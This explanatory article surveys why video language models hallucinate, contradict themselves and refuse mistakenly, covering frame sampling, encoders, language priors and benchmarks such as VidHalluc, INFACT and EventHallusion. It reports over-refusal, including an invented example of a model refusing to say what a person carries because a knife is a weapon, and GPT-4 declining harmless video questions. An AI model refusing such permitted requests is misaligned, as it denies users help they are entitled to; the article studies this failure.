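# Hallucination, self-contradiction and mistaken refusal when multimodal language models answer factual questions about videos

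## How video language models answer questions, and three ways they fail

A video language model receives frames of a video, sometimes with sound, and answers questions about it in text. A user might ask what happened in a clip, how many people appear, or what someone did before leaving the room. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists question answering, content moderation and surveillance among the uses of these models. They are a type of multimodal language model, which takes in pictures, sound or video as well as text.

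Video language models write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. A model may describe an action that nobody in the clip performs, give two contradictory answers, or refuse a harmless question as though the user wanted help with a crime. The same process produces all of these replies, and its first step discards most of the video.

### From video to answer

A ten-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, but the model receives only a small set of them, chosen by a process called frame sampling. In July 2024 the InternVL team published a model card, or documentation page, for InternVL2-8B. Its sample code divides a clip into equal segments and takes the middle frame of each, with 32 segments by default and 8 in the worked example. The team used 16 frames when it tested the model on MVBench, a set of questions about short videos. Taking 16 frames from a ten-minute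 clip means one frame every 37.5 seconds, or fewer than one in a thousand. A five-second action at a random point in the clip has about a 13% chance of appearing in any of those frames, so sampling is a likely cause of some errors.

Each chosen frame goes to a visual encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. The usual type, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into small square patches and produces one list, or vector, for each patch. InternVL2 resizes every frame to 448 × 448 pixels, gets 1,024 vectors from it, and merges them in groups of four, leaving 256.

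A language model cannot use these vectors as they stand. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of its own format. A connector (many papers say "projector") converts the encoder's output into that format. The results are visual tokens, and they stand in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question. Sixteen InternVL2 frames make 4,096 of them. Yoon and colleagues write the whole chain with a visual encoder V, a projector P and a language model L. For frames v and a question x, the answer is

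y = L(P(V(v)), x).

The language model does not produce y in one go. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the visual tokens, the question and whatever it has already written. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

p(y₁ | video, question) × p(y₂ | video, question, y₁) × p(y₃ | video, question, y₁, y₂) × …

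Greedy decoding means picking the most probable token every time. *VideoLLaMA 2* (Cheng, Leng and colleagues, 2024) used it for all tests except captioning, where it allowed a little randomness.

The frames influence the answer only by shifting the probabilities of each next word, and no separate component checks the finished sentence against the video. The wording of the question, the words already written and the language model's training on text before it received any images also shift these probabilities. Once an answer begins "The person slices", some words become likely almost regardless of what the frames contain.

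### VideoLLaMA 2, InternVL2 and Qwen-VL

Much of the research on these errors used open models from 2024, whose weights (the numbers learned in training, also called parameters) anyone can download. The table shows the make-up of one mid-sized model from each of the three main families, as reported by the developers.

| | VideoLLaMA 2 (7B) | InternVL2-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | InternViT, 300 million parameters | Vision transformer, 675 million parameters |
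| Connector | Convolution across space and time | Small feed-forward network | Small feed-forward network that merges 2 × 2 patches |
| Language model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | InternLM2.5-7B-chat | Qwen2, 7.6 billion parameters |
| Frames per video | 8 or 16 | 16 in the developers' video tests | 2 per second, up to 16,384 tokens per video |
| Training stages | Connector; then connector and language model | Connector; then everything | Encoder; then everything; then language model |

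VideoLLaMA 2 comes from DAMO Academy, a research institute of the Chinese company Alibaba. Cheng and colleagues chose an image encoder, CLIP, because it works with any way of sampling frames. CLIP processes each frame alone, so the model can first represent movement in the connector, which computes weighted sums over small blocks of neighbouring positions in successive frames. In the team's design experiments, this connector reduced eight frames to 576 visual tokens, an average of 72 per frame, against 256 in InternVL2. It had the best average score over three benchmarks, 45.1%, but plain averaging over the same blocks reached 44.6%.

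Some versions of VideoLLaMA 2 also have an audio branch with its own encoder and connector. When a training video had no soundtrack, the developers filled the audio input with zeros. Cheng and colleagues describe an improved version, VideoLLaMA 2.1. VideoLLaMA 3 followed in 2025.

InternVL2, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and partner institutions, processes each frame separately in its encoder and connector, so only the language model compares frames. The sample code labels the frames "Frame1", "Frame2" and so on, which gives their order but not how many seconds separate them. The language model also has nearly all of the parameters. According to the developers' announcement, *InternVL2*, the encoder of the 8B model has 304 million parameters, the connector 34 million and the language model 7.74 billion.

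InternVL2's context window, the longest sequence a model handles, was about 8,000 tokens during training. At 256 tokens each, 32 frames would fill it, leaving no room for a question. According to the InternVL documentation, the developers used 16 frames in their tests on MVBench and Video-MME, another video benchmark.

The successor, InternVL 2.5, kept this architecture. In *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) attributed its gains to better data, training and test-time methods. They also found that the language model was far more sensitive to bad data than the encoder. A few thousand anomalous examples in the final training stage were enough to make the model repeat itself in loops. InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 came out in 2025.

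Alibaba's Qwen team has changed how its Qwen-VL models handle time with every generation. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) samples two frames per second and has the encoder process them in pairs. To limit the computation for long videos, it lowers the resolution of the frames until the whole video fits into 16,384 tokens. A ten-minute clip gives 1,200 frames, or 600 pairs, so the cap, taken literally, leaves about 27 tokens per pair, compared with 64 for a single image of 224 × 224 pixels. Qwen2-VL thus gets far more frames than InternVL2 from the same clip, but with far less detail in each.

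Qwen2-VL numbered its frames in order, so the numbers gave no information about speed. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes tying the numbers to actual time. The team dropped this method nine months later because the numbers became large and sparse on long videos, and because it needed expensive training data at many frame rates. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a simpler method, which puts the time as text before each group of frames, for example "3.0 seconds". Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so that fine visual detail can reach the language model by more than one path.

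Frame limits have also risen. In their tests, the developers allowed up to 768 frames per video for Qwen2.5-VL and up to 2,048 for Qwen3-VL. For an hour of film, those limits allow one frame every 4.7 seconds and one every 1.8 seconds, respectively, whereas 16 frames would give one every 3.75 minutes.

A 2024 result for "Qwen" describes a model several generations old, because Alibaba updated the line quickly in 2026. In September it released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which handles text, images, audio and video in one model (TechNode, *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context*, 2026). On November 11 it opened a preview of its flagship Qwen4-Max, which accepts image and video input (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window*, 2026). In early December it released the weights of a smaller multimodal model, Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba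 opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

All three 2024 models trained on images and videos paired with text. But Wang and colleagues state that training scored Qwen2-VL only on the text tokens it predicted, and Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of objective. Under this objective, a model that guesses the right words of a training answer without using the frames scores just as well as one that uses them. The language models inside VideoLLaMA 2 and InternVL2 were already chat models, with tendencies to answer or decline questions that predate any video training.

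Some papers use the name "Video-LLaMA-2" for the 2024 model VideoLLaMA 2, while others use it for the version of the original 2023 Video-LLaMA built on Meta's language model Llama 2. The two systems have different connectors and very different scores. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the original Video-LLaMA got 12.4% on ActivityNet-QA, a benchmark of open questions about human activities, and VideoLLaMA 2 with 16 frames got 50.2%. Readers can usually tell which one a paper tested from the language model and the number of frames. The name "QwenVL" is also ambiguous. It can mean the first Qwen-VL of 2023 or any of its successors, so only the exact version, preferably with its size, identifies the model.

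### A melon, a knife and three bad answers

In an invented example, a silent twenty-second clip shows a kitchen. A person walks in with a melon under one arm and a knife in the other hand, puts both on the table and walks out. Nobody cuts anything. Even eight frames would be enough to show this, because under InternVL2's sampling rule the last one falls at 18.75 seconds, when the melon is whole on the table.

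A user asks what the person in a video does with the knife, and the model replies, "The person slices the melon into wedges and arranges them on a plate." This is a hallucination, a fluent and plausible statement that the video contradicts or does not support, or that is false of the world. More precisely, it is a faithfulness error, because it conflicts with what the video shows, and a viewer could catch it by watching the clip again. If the model had added that melons grow on trees, that would be a factual error, a conflict with established knowledge about the world, which watching the clip again would not reveal.

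*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video language models, describes an error similar to the slicing. In a test with artificial videos, a model may report that a watermelon breaks after a shot, although it stays intact. The survey defines video hallucination more narrowly, as plausible output that contradicts the observable evidence in the video, so the melon tree would not count.

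Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types according to one criterion, whether there is visual evidence for the thing the model claims:

- In *dynamic distortion* the evidence is there, but the model gets its relations wrong. It may misstate the order, length or number of events, or blend two people or two scenes into one.
- In *content fabrication* there is no clear visual evidence for the claim. The model completes the scene from what usually goes together, such as an object and an action or a place and an event, or it lets the soundtrack override the picture.

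Their example is the output "The person is standing up". This is a distortion if the video shows the person sitting down, and a fabrication if it shows no change between sitting and standing. By this rule the sliced melon is a fabrication, and sound cannot have caused it because the clip is silent. A claim that the person leaves the kitchen before putting the melon down would be a distortion.

The rule is useful, but it sorts errors by what the video shows, and a model receives only sampled frames. Suppose a person sits down between two sampled frames and the model reports that they stood up. A viewer of the full video would call this a distortion, though the model's input didn't show the movement. The survey's definition also requires a contradiction, while its account of fabrication requires only that evidence be missing. A claim about something that happens off screen lacks evidence but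 doesn't contradict the video, so it fits the account of fabrication but not the definition. An error's label is therefore weak evidence of its cause, even though Huang and colleagues call their scheme "mechanism-driven".

The user now asks whether the person cuts the melon, and the model correctly answers "No." The user then asks how many pieces the person cuts it into, and the model answers "Four." This is self-contradiction, which means giving answers to related questions about one video that cannot all be true. The second question contains a false premise, an assumption that is not true of the video, and the model answers as if it were true. Yoon and colleagues show the same pattern in a real model, which correctly answered that a video contained no cat but named a breed when they asked for the cat's breed.

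If a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers must be wrong, so a checker can detect the error without watching the clip. Consistent answers can still both be wrong, as they would be if a model answered "yes" and then "four".

Some questions are unanswerable, meaning that the supplied video does not settle them. Whether the melon is ripe is one example. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Yoon and colleagues also count questions with false premises as unanswerable. They credit a model for declining such a question only if it also gives the right reason. If a question asks about a cat that never appears, "There is no cat in the video" would pass, but a complaint about the lighting would not. They also measure how often a model that has learned to abstain starts declining questions it used to answer correctly.

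In the third failure, the user asks only what the person is carrying, and the model replies, "I can't help with this, as the video involves a weapon and possibly illegal activity." This is a safety refusal, which means declining to answer a request judged harmful or illegal. The question is harmless and the correct answer is a melon and a kitchen knife, so the reply is also an over-refusal, a safety refusal of a harmless request. The reply doesn't misdescribe the clip's events, so a test that looks only for hallucinated actions would miss this failure.

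Abstention and safety refusal can both begin with "I can't answer that", so a count of refusals may combine them. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of commercial models, includes examples of both. Lu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro videos as still images. GPT-4 consistently recognised that blank videos contained nothing to describe and was right to decline, whereas Gemini often gave irrelevant replies. GPT-4 also frequently declined to answer questions about simulated videos, which Lu and colleagues attributed to its "stringent safety protocols". This looks like over-refusal, at least where the questions were harmless. The study was small and qualitative, with about 230 hand-made cases across text, code, images and video, and the models it tested are now three years old.

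Developers intend some refusals. The InternVL2-8B model card says the team encouraged the model to produce text that "complies with ethical and legal requirements". It does not explain how the team did this, or how they kept the model from also refusing harmless questions, such as those about kitchen knives.

Replies like these could have several causes. The model may receive too few frames of the video, or too little detail in each. It may receive the evidence but give more weight to a language prior, an expectation learned from training data that favours an answer whatever the video shows. For example, it may say that a melon was sliced because that is what usually happens when there is a melon and a knife. Training and scoring may also favour giving an answer over admitting that the video does not settle the question. For refusals on grounds of illegality, the main suspected cause is safety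 training that makes the model respond to a word or an object instead of to what the user wants.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions. If errors come from missing frames, supplying the right frames should fix them. If they come from a language prior, they should persist even when the evidence is clearly visible, and the wrong answers should lean towards whatever is typical. If they come from pressure to answer, the model should improve once training rewards abstaining, even if its visual perception stays the same. Over-refusals should occur where there are alarming words or objects, even in clips that the same model can describe correctly.

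## The view that models see too little of the video

According to the first explanation, most errors about videos begin before the language model writes a word, because it cannot report a movement that is missing from its input. Sampling leaves out some frames. Encoders trained on still images represent the contents of a frame better than the changes between frames, and some connectors then average neighbouring frames together. In a long video, the system may also select the wrong part. The language model therefore receives incomplete or irrelevant information and fills the gaps with something plausible.

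If this view is right, errors should concentrate on movement, order and brief events, and become rarer when the model is given the right frames. Good evidence supports both predictions, but the experiments also show how many errors remain even with those frames.

### Frames that never arrive

A low frame rate can make a question about a video unanswerable even for people. *Time Blindness* (2025) describes an experiment with artificial videos whose content appears only in the change from frame to frame. Three people identified more than 95% of them at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10, and none at one frame per second, a common rate for video language models. The models scored 0% at every rate, and training on 1,100 such videos did not help, so these models lacked something besides frames.

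With ordinary videos, sampling causes some errors. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave its models 16 frames per clip and traced one wrong answer to evidence that those frames missed. But simply adding frames is a poor solution. *AdaFocus* (2026) compares two ways of feeding long videos to models with about 7 billion parameters. Sending one frame per second, up to 512 frames, gave 62.40% on Video-MME, while choosing varied frames relevant to the question gave 68.15%. The paper attributes this difference to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its input, being spread too thinly over a very long sequence. Models that handle long inputs better might close the gap.

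### Movement lost inside the model

Even when a model receives the frames, its encoder may not represent what happens between them. Han and colleagues tested this by asking whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. The clips show events that cannot naturally run in reverse, and people judged 89.2% of them correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 59.9% correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 49.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

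To find where the information is lost, Han and colleagues froze several encoders and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each encoder's output. If a probe learns to tell whether a video is playing forwards or backwards, the encoder's output contains that information. Probes on the encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL scored 49.5% and 50.7%, while probes on three encoders trained on video scored between 81.1% and 88.8%.

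This comparison puts the Qwen encoders at a slight disadvantage. The probe pools all the vectors without regard to their order, so an encoder that handles every frame separately has to score about 50%. A language model also receives the position of each frame. But when the researchers fine-tuned the language models and connectors of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on forward and backward clips, the scores stayed at 49.5% and 49.3%, so the language models did not identify the direction from the sequence of frames.

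The connector also matters. Han and colleagues attached one of the video-trained encoders, InternVideo2, to a language model and trained the language model and connector on the same task. With 256 visual tokens per clip, a connector that kept all 16 time steps and merged only neighbouring patches reached 92.0%, while one that reduced the time steps to four reached 78.8%. The Q-Former, a widely used design that condenses the whole clip into a fixed number of tokens, stayed near chance. VideoLLaMA 2's connector also merges successive frames, so it may have a similar weakness, although the experiment did not include it.

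The best complete system in the study scored 98.1%, higher than people did. Without forward and backward clips in its training data, the same system scored 50.7%. A suitable encoder and connector made the task learnable, but the model still had to learn to use the information they passed on.

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) found a structural reason for such losses in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its encoder merges neighbouring frames with nearly identical filters, in effect averaging them. After that, no patch in the encoder can use information from other time steps, so the language model has to make every comparison between them. On simple camera movements such as pans and zooms, the eight models tested scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. Guessing among the six options gives 16.7%, and people scored 98%.

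In another test, Sethuraman and colleagues replaced each frame with four mostly black copies, each showing a different fifth or so of the picture, so a viewer had to combine several frames to see the scene. People kept 97% of their correct answers to questions about time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74% accuracy to 8%. The test allowed models to say they could not tell, so some of the lost answers may be abstentions instead of hallucinations. When the researchers put the same partial frames side by side in a single image, every model regained most of its lost accuracy, which suggests that the models could read the pieces but could not combine them across time.

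On some questions, a model shown the frames out of order does little better than one shown no video. *TimeBlind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3.0% on the paper's paired test with shuffled frames and 1.5% with no video.

### Lookalike clips and reversed actions

If encoders lose such differences, models should confuse clips that share a theme but show different actions. Li, Im and Fazli (2024) built *VidHalluc*, a benchmark of 5,002 videos and 9,295 questions, around such clips. They looked for pairs whose similarity was above 0.9 in CLIP or SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The first kind of encoder, common in video language models, represents the two clips as nearly the same even though they look different.

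Li and colleagues asked about the main action in paired video clips in two ways. The multiple-choice version offers four actions, including the correct one and the one from the other clip. The yes/no version asks the same question about both clips, and the model must answer "yes" for one and "no" for the other to be correct. Random guessing gives 25% in either version. Most models scored at least 20 percentage points higher on multiple choice. VideoLLaMA 2 scored 83.84% on multiple choice and 50.04% on yes/no, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.95% and 81.15%.

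Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the similarity of the clips. When a question names only one action, they argue, the model has nothing to compare it with and struggles to say "no". The view that models see too little does not easily explain the gap, because VideoLLaMA 2 used 16 frames in both versions, and they were usually enough for it to pick the right action over the lookalike. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts a yes/no pair only if both answers are right. A model that got 84% of single questions right, with independent errors, would get about 70% of pairs. The remaining 20 points probably have more to do with how the model answers than with what it sees.

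The event-ordering results fit the view better. The researchers joined two consecutive clips and asked models to put two actions in order, or to name one if they detected only one. VideoLLaMA 2 got 26.17%, most models got less than 50%, and people got 90.17%. In nearly half of the wrong answers, models reported a single action for the whole video. The number of frames cannot explain the low scores, since GPT-4o got 82.00% with the same 16 frames per video as VideoLLaMA 2, and VILA1.5 got 63.33% with eight.

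Changing the visual features did help with ordering. When the researchers used DINOv2 to give more weight to the most prominent regions of each frame, VideoLLaMA 2's ordering score rose to 44.50% without retraining. Its yes/no score did not improve, which again suggests that the two tests detect different problems.

Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MHBench*, kept the objects the same and varied the movement. In a pilot, they took 100 clips of single actions, such as opening a book, and made a reversed and a frozen version of each. They then asked 11 models whether the original, reversed and frozen versions each showed the original action. No model answered correctly for all three versions of any clip.

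The full benchmark has 1,200 videos of 20 kinds of action, in which people complete an action, complete its opposite, or handle the same objects without completing either. Models are scored on pairs of questions, and they pass a pair if they confirm what happens in the video and deny what doesn't. Guessing would give 25%, and the best of the 11 models, MiniGPT4-Video, got 33.5%. A model listed as "Video-LLaMA2" got 93.5% of questions right when the answer was "yes", 3.0% when it was "no", and 1.4% of pairs. Its entry cites the VideoLLaMA 2 paper but lists Llama 2 as the language model, so it may be the older Video-LLaMA.

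Unlike the models that leaned towards "yes", LLaVA-NeXT-Video leaned towards "no", getting 13.2% of the "yes" questions right and 81.5% of the "no" questions. One would expect opposite leanings from models that cannot tell the versions apart. If the visual input does not determine the answer, the model falls back on a habit from training, which differs between models. Kong and colleagues also observe that the top models had encoders well suited to video, although those models also differed from the rest in training data and language model.

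### Answers that survive a scrambled video

A more direct test is to alter a video and check whether the answer changes. Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, did this with 9,800 questions, each about a different video. Some questions test faithfulness to the video, and others test factual knowledge, such as whether the steps of a repair appear in a sensible order. The benchmark has four modes:

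- *Base* uses the original video.
- *Visual Degradation* adds noise, blur or heavy compression.
- *Evidence Corruption* adds irrelevant or misleading captions, faulty subtitles, or small pixel changes designed to confuse encoders.
- *Temporal Intervention* shuffles or reverses the frames, for questions that depend on their order.

Degraded pictures and false captions do not change the right answer, so a reliable model should keep it. The Resist Rate measures how often it does:

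Resist Rate = questions answered correctly both before and after the change ÷ questions answered correctly before it.

Scrambling the frames, by contrast, should make the original answer invalid. The Temporal Sensitivity Score measures how often the model abandons that answer:

The Temporal Sensitivity Score is the share of a model's correct answers to order-dependent questions that the model does not repeat after scrambling.

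A model that gets 100 such questions right and keeps 90 of those answers when the frames are out of order scores 0.10. The table shows results for six of the 14 models, all with 16 frames per video. "Sensitivity" is the Temporal Sensitivity Score, averaged over shuffling and reversal.

| Model | Faithfulness accuracy | Faithfulness sensitivity | Factual accuracy without video | Factual accuracy with video | Factual sensitivity |
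|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 0.434 | 0.102 | 0.272 | 0.407 | 0.000 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.606 | 0.206 | 0.298 | 0.498 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.557 | 0.207 | 0.296 | 0.541 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.602 | 0.269 | 0.305 | 0.521 | 0.243 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.687 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.678 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.784 | 0.537 | 0.305 | 0.752 | 0.719 |

VideoLLaMA2-7B got 27.2% of the factual questions right from their wording alone and 40.7% with the video, so the frames did help. But its sensitivity was zero, meaning that it never changed a correct answer to an order-dependent factual question when the researchers shuffled or reversed the frames, so the order of events made no difference to those answers.

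A score of exactly zero may have causes other than a weak encoder, though. Seven other open models also scored 0.000. The order-dependent factual questions are yes-or-no questions about whether a sequence of steps is logical, and a model that always answers "yes" scores zero on them even if its encoder is good. Some of the benchmark's repair videos also show the steps in the wrong order before any scrambling. If the scrambled set includes these videos, a model that keeps answering "no" is right but loses points.

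The faithfulness questions have more varied answers, and VideoLLaMA2-7B scored 0.102 on them. The model therefore had some sensitivity to order, but the score is still very low. In a control with seven other models, scrambling changed 4.5% to 9% of answers even on questions where order should not matter.

Gemini 3 Flash did best and GPT-5.1 second best on both kinds of question. Without video, all the models in the table score about the same on factual questions, so the two leaders' advantage comes from using the video better rather than guessing better. Video language models therefore need not be completely insensitive to order. But even Gemini 3 Flash kept 46% of its correct answers to order-dependent faithfulness questions after the frames no longer supported them.

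Two other results from Yang and colleagues are evidence against the view that models simply lack visual detail. On a sample of 500 videos, accuracy levelled off at about 16 frames, and increasing to 32 did not consistently improve temporal sensitivity. Poor picture quality also did less harm than irrelevant or misleading captions. VideoLLaMA2-7B kept 76.4% of its correct faithfulness answers under noise, blur and compression, but only 56.4% with such captions.

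### Finding the right ten seconds

In long videos, a model can also fail because the frames it receives miss the relevant moment. Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*, measured how much this matters with 2,522 questions about 227 videos. The median video lasts 26 minutes, and the median clue (the stretch that contains the answer) lasts ten seconds. Sixteen evenly spaced frames have only about a 10% chance of including such a clue.

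Gong and colleagues tested three systems. EVA and VideoMind first find the stretch of video relevant to the question, a step called temporal grounding, and then answer from that stretch. Video-R1, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-VL, has no separate grounding step. Over 60,008 runs, the researchers overrode one stage at a time and left the rest unchanged. For grounding, they gave each system the correct time span, a random span of the same length, a span of the same length from a part of the video without evidence, or the whole video. They also ran EVA and VideoMind with the spans chosen by those systems' own grounding modules. The table shows the share of correct answers.

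| Part of the video supplied | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct span | 46.6% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| Span chosen by the system | 34.1% | 35.9% | – |
| Whole video | 27.0% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| Random span | 29.0% | 31.4% | 30.6% |
| Span without evidence | 27.2% | 30.6% | 30.7% |

Using the correct span instead of a random one raised scores by 17.6 points for EVA, 17.9 for VideoMind and 16.6 for Video-R1. Spans chosen by the systems' own grounding modules beat a random span by only 5.0 points in EVA and 4.5 in VideoMind, about a quarter of that gain. VideoMind scored barely higher with its own span than with the whole video. The questions and the later stages stayed the same, so these results are direct evidence that looking in the wrong part of the video causes errors. They are stronger evidence than a comparison of scores from different benchmarks, none of which predicted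 how much a system would gain from the correct span.

Accuracy changed little when the researchers widened the span to as much as eight times its length. At sixteen times, accuracy fell clearly for EVA and Video-R1 but not for VideoMind. A grounding module therefore needs to find the right region, but precise start and end points matter much less.

Gong and colleagues then kept the correct span but either removed frames from it or replaced them with frames from at least a minute away in the same video, leaving the time labels unchanged. Removing three quarters of the frames lowered EVA's score by 5.7 points and Video-R1's by 1.7, though neither drop was statistically clear. Replacing three quarters lowered their scores by 6.7 and 4.3 points. The researchers conclude that wrong evidence is substantially more harmful than missing evidence.

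That conclusion is plausible, but "substantially" is too strong. The difference is only one point for EVA. When half the frames were wrong or missing, EVA and VideoMind scored about the same in either case. Only Video-R1 did clearly worse with wrong frames, scoring 41.2% compared with 47.2% when frames were missing.

The paper also describes grounding as having about four times the effect of corrupting frames, but this ratio depends on how severe each intervention is. Half the frames from a ten-second span can still show the same event several times, whereas a random span usually misses it.

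Even with the correct span, all three systems got more than half of the questions wrong. Giving them the correct span instead of a random one removed only about a quarter of their errors. The study counts wrong answers, not unsupported statements, so it does not directly measure how much the correct span would reduce hallucination.

The main objection to this explanation concerns the spans without evidence. The systems had no evidence to use there, yet at most 1.7% of their outputs in any grounding condition counted as abstentions. Missing evidence explains why they could not answer correctly, but not why they answered instead of abstaining. The set-up did encourage answers, since an abstention counted as wrong. When EVA had to work from the whole video without its frame-selection tool, it first refused to answer a fifth of the questions, and the researchers used a follow-up prompt to force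 an answer.

The evidence is sometimes present in the model. *ORDO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B represents whether something speeds up or slows down, but that this information does not reach its answer. Sethuraman and colleagues could read a clip's direction from Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, although Han and colleagues' probe found nothing there.

A person who had missed the decisive moment in a video would usually be unsure of the answer. But when Yang and colleagues asked eight open models to rate their confidence on factual questions, the models reported confidence of 70% or more for about 90% of the 888 wrong answers the researchers could analyse.

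## The view that learned expectations override the video

Learned expectations might explain why models are so confident in their wrong answers, which missing frames do not explain. On this view, the wording of a question and the objects in the frames already make the model likely to give one answer, because they usually appeared with that answer in the training data. When that answer is wrong, the video often does not shift the model far enough away from it.

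Even without a video, a language model gives every possible answer to a question x some probability. Let a be the typical answer and b the true one. The effect of a video v is then a shift s in the logarithm of the odds between them:

log [p(a | v, x) ÷ p(b | v, x)] = log [p(a | x) ÷ p(b | x)] + s

In the kitchen example, suppose that from the question alone the model gives "slices the melon" a probability of 95% and the correct answer, "puts the melon down", 5%. If the frames shift these 19 to 1 odds fivefold towards the correct answer, the wrong one is still favoured by 3.8 to 1, a probability of 79%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable answer, so the model still replies "slices the melon", as it would if the frames had no effect.

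The model in this example does use the video, since the same frames would have corrected an expectation of 3 to 1. On this view, accuracy should drop when a video shows something unusual, even if it is clearly visible. This is hard to test because unusual events are often also brief or confusing to watch.

A model's score without the video gives an upper limit on the share of its correct answers that could have come from expectations alone. In tests by Yang and colleagues, VideoLLaMA2-7B scored about two thirds as high on factual questions without the video as with it, so up to two thirds of its correct answers may not have needed the frames. The limit is 63% for InternVL3-8B, which got 29.5% right without the video and 46.5% with it, and about 41% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures include lucky guesses.

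### Common and uncommon events

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *EventHallusion*, trace the expectations to two stages of training. The language model first learns from text which events are frequent, such as a person drinking coffee. It then learns from captioned pictures which events go with which objects. Video training data is expensive, so models learn many of these links from still images. Video-LLaVA and ShareGPT4Video both answered that a girl shown with a bicycle was riding it, although she was not.

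The benchmark has 400 mostly short videos and 711 questions. The researchers blurred any captions in the picture, so that models could not read the answer, and divided the material into three sets:

- *Entire*: an uncommon event fills the whole video. Three annotators had to agree that it was uncommon. The question asks whether a plausible common event happened, and the right answer is "no".
- *Mix*: the video contains both common and uncommon events. Some questions ask whether the common event fills the entire video, and others whether anything unexpected happened.
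- *Misleading*: the video shows an everyday event, and the question asks about a different everyday event involving the same objects. The right answer is again "no".

For the first two sets, the researchers also asked the models for free descriptions, which GPT-4o graded. For example, one video shows a woman on a paddle board falling into the water, and a description has to mention the fall. The table shows six of the 11 models, none of them from the VideoLLaMA 2, InternVL2 or Qwen-VL families.

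| Model | *Misleading*, yes/no | *Entire*, yes/no | *Entire*, description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4Video | 6.9% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Video-LLaVA | 41.2% | 30.7% | 8.3% |
| VILA | 83.3% | 53.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4V | 92.2% | 57.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.1% | 61.4% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.7% |

Low scores on the yes/no questions could come from a habit of answering "yes" rather than from an expectation of common events. A model with that habit would fail both sets whatever it expected, and ShareGPT4Video comes close to failing both. Results on *Mix*, the set in which "yes" is sometimes right, point to the same habit, because all 11 models did better on its yes/no questions than on those in *Entire*. Zhang and colleagues write that most models did worse on *Mix* than on *Entire*, which is true of the descriptions but not of the yes/no questions.

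Comparing *Misleading* with *Entire* largely removes this problem, since the right answer is "no" in both. The questions in both sets name a common event that did not happen, but the real event is uncommon only in *Entire*. Ten of the 11 models did worse on *Entire*, and the average difference across all 11 was about 19 percentage points. This is the best evidence in the study that unusual content itself causes errors, but it is not conclusive. The two sets use different videos, and falling off a paddle board may look more like paddling than one everyday action looks like another.

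The researchers also asked two models about the objects in the videos. The models recognised the objects about as well as people did but were far worse than people at recognising the events. The models may be identifying the bicycle and inferring that someone is riding it, but the results fit equally well with their encoders losing information about movement.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial models did better because they contain more powerful language models. This is awkward for the theory, because a more powerful language model should also be better at predicting what usually happens. GPT-4o had presumably learned expectations about everyday events too, and it still rejected every false one in *Misleading*. Strong expectations are therefore not enough to cause errors, and the visual evidence must also be weak or be given too little weight.

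### Videos that break the laws of nature

Video generators make it possible to test expectations that hardly any real footage violates. For *VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), five experts wrote 141 prompts meant to produce impossible or implausible scenes. Seven generators, including OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, turned them into 987 videos. The experts then wrote 3,233 questions, of which 2,433 form the test.

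The paper states formally what makes a good test question. Let V be the video, Q the question, C a description in words of the situation, and d a measure of how much two answers differ in meaning. The aim is to

maximise d[video model(V, Q), human(V, Q)]

subject to d[language model(C, Q), human(C, Q)] ≤ ε and d[human(C, Q), human(V, Q)] ≥ δ.

The first condition is that the language model, given only text, predicts what people would ordinarily expect. The second is that the video contradicts this expectation so plainly that people who watch it answer differently. Among cases that met both conditions, the experts looked for those where the video model's answer differed most from the human answer.

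In the best-known example, someone shoots a watermelon, which explodes and then becomes whole again. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL all failed to identify this as impossible. When asked to explain the scene, Qwen2.5-VL gave ordinary reasons, such as the bullet missing or the gun being a toy. The reasoning model VideoChat-R1 described another video, in which a feather and a rock fall, as a classic demonstration of Galileo's principle, which it was not.

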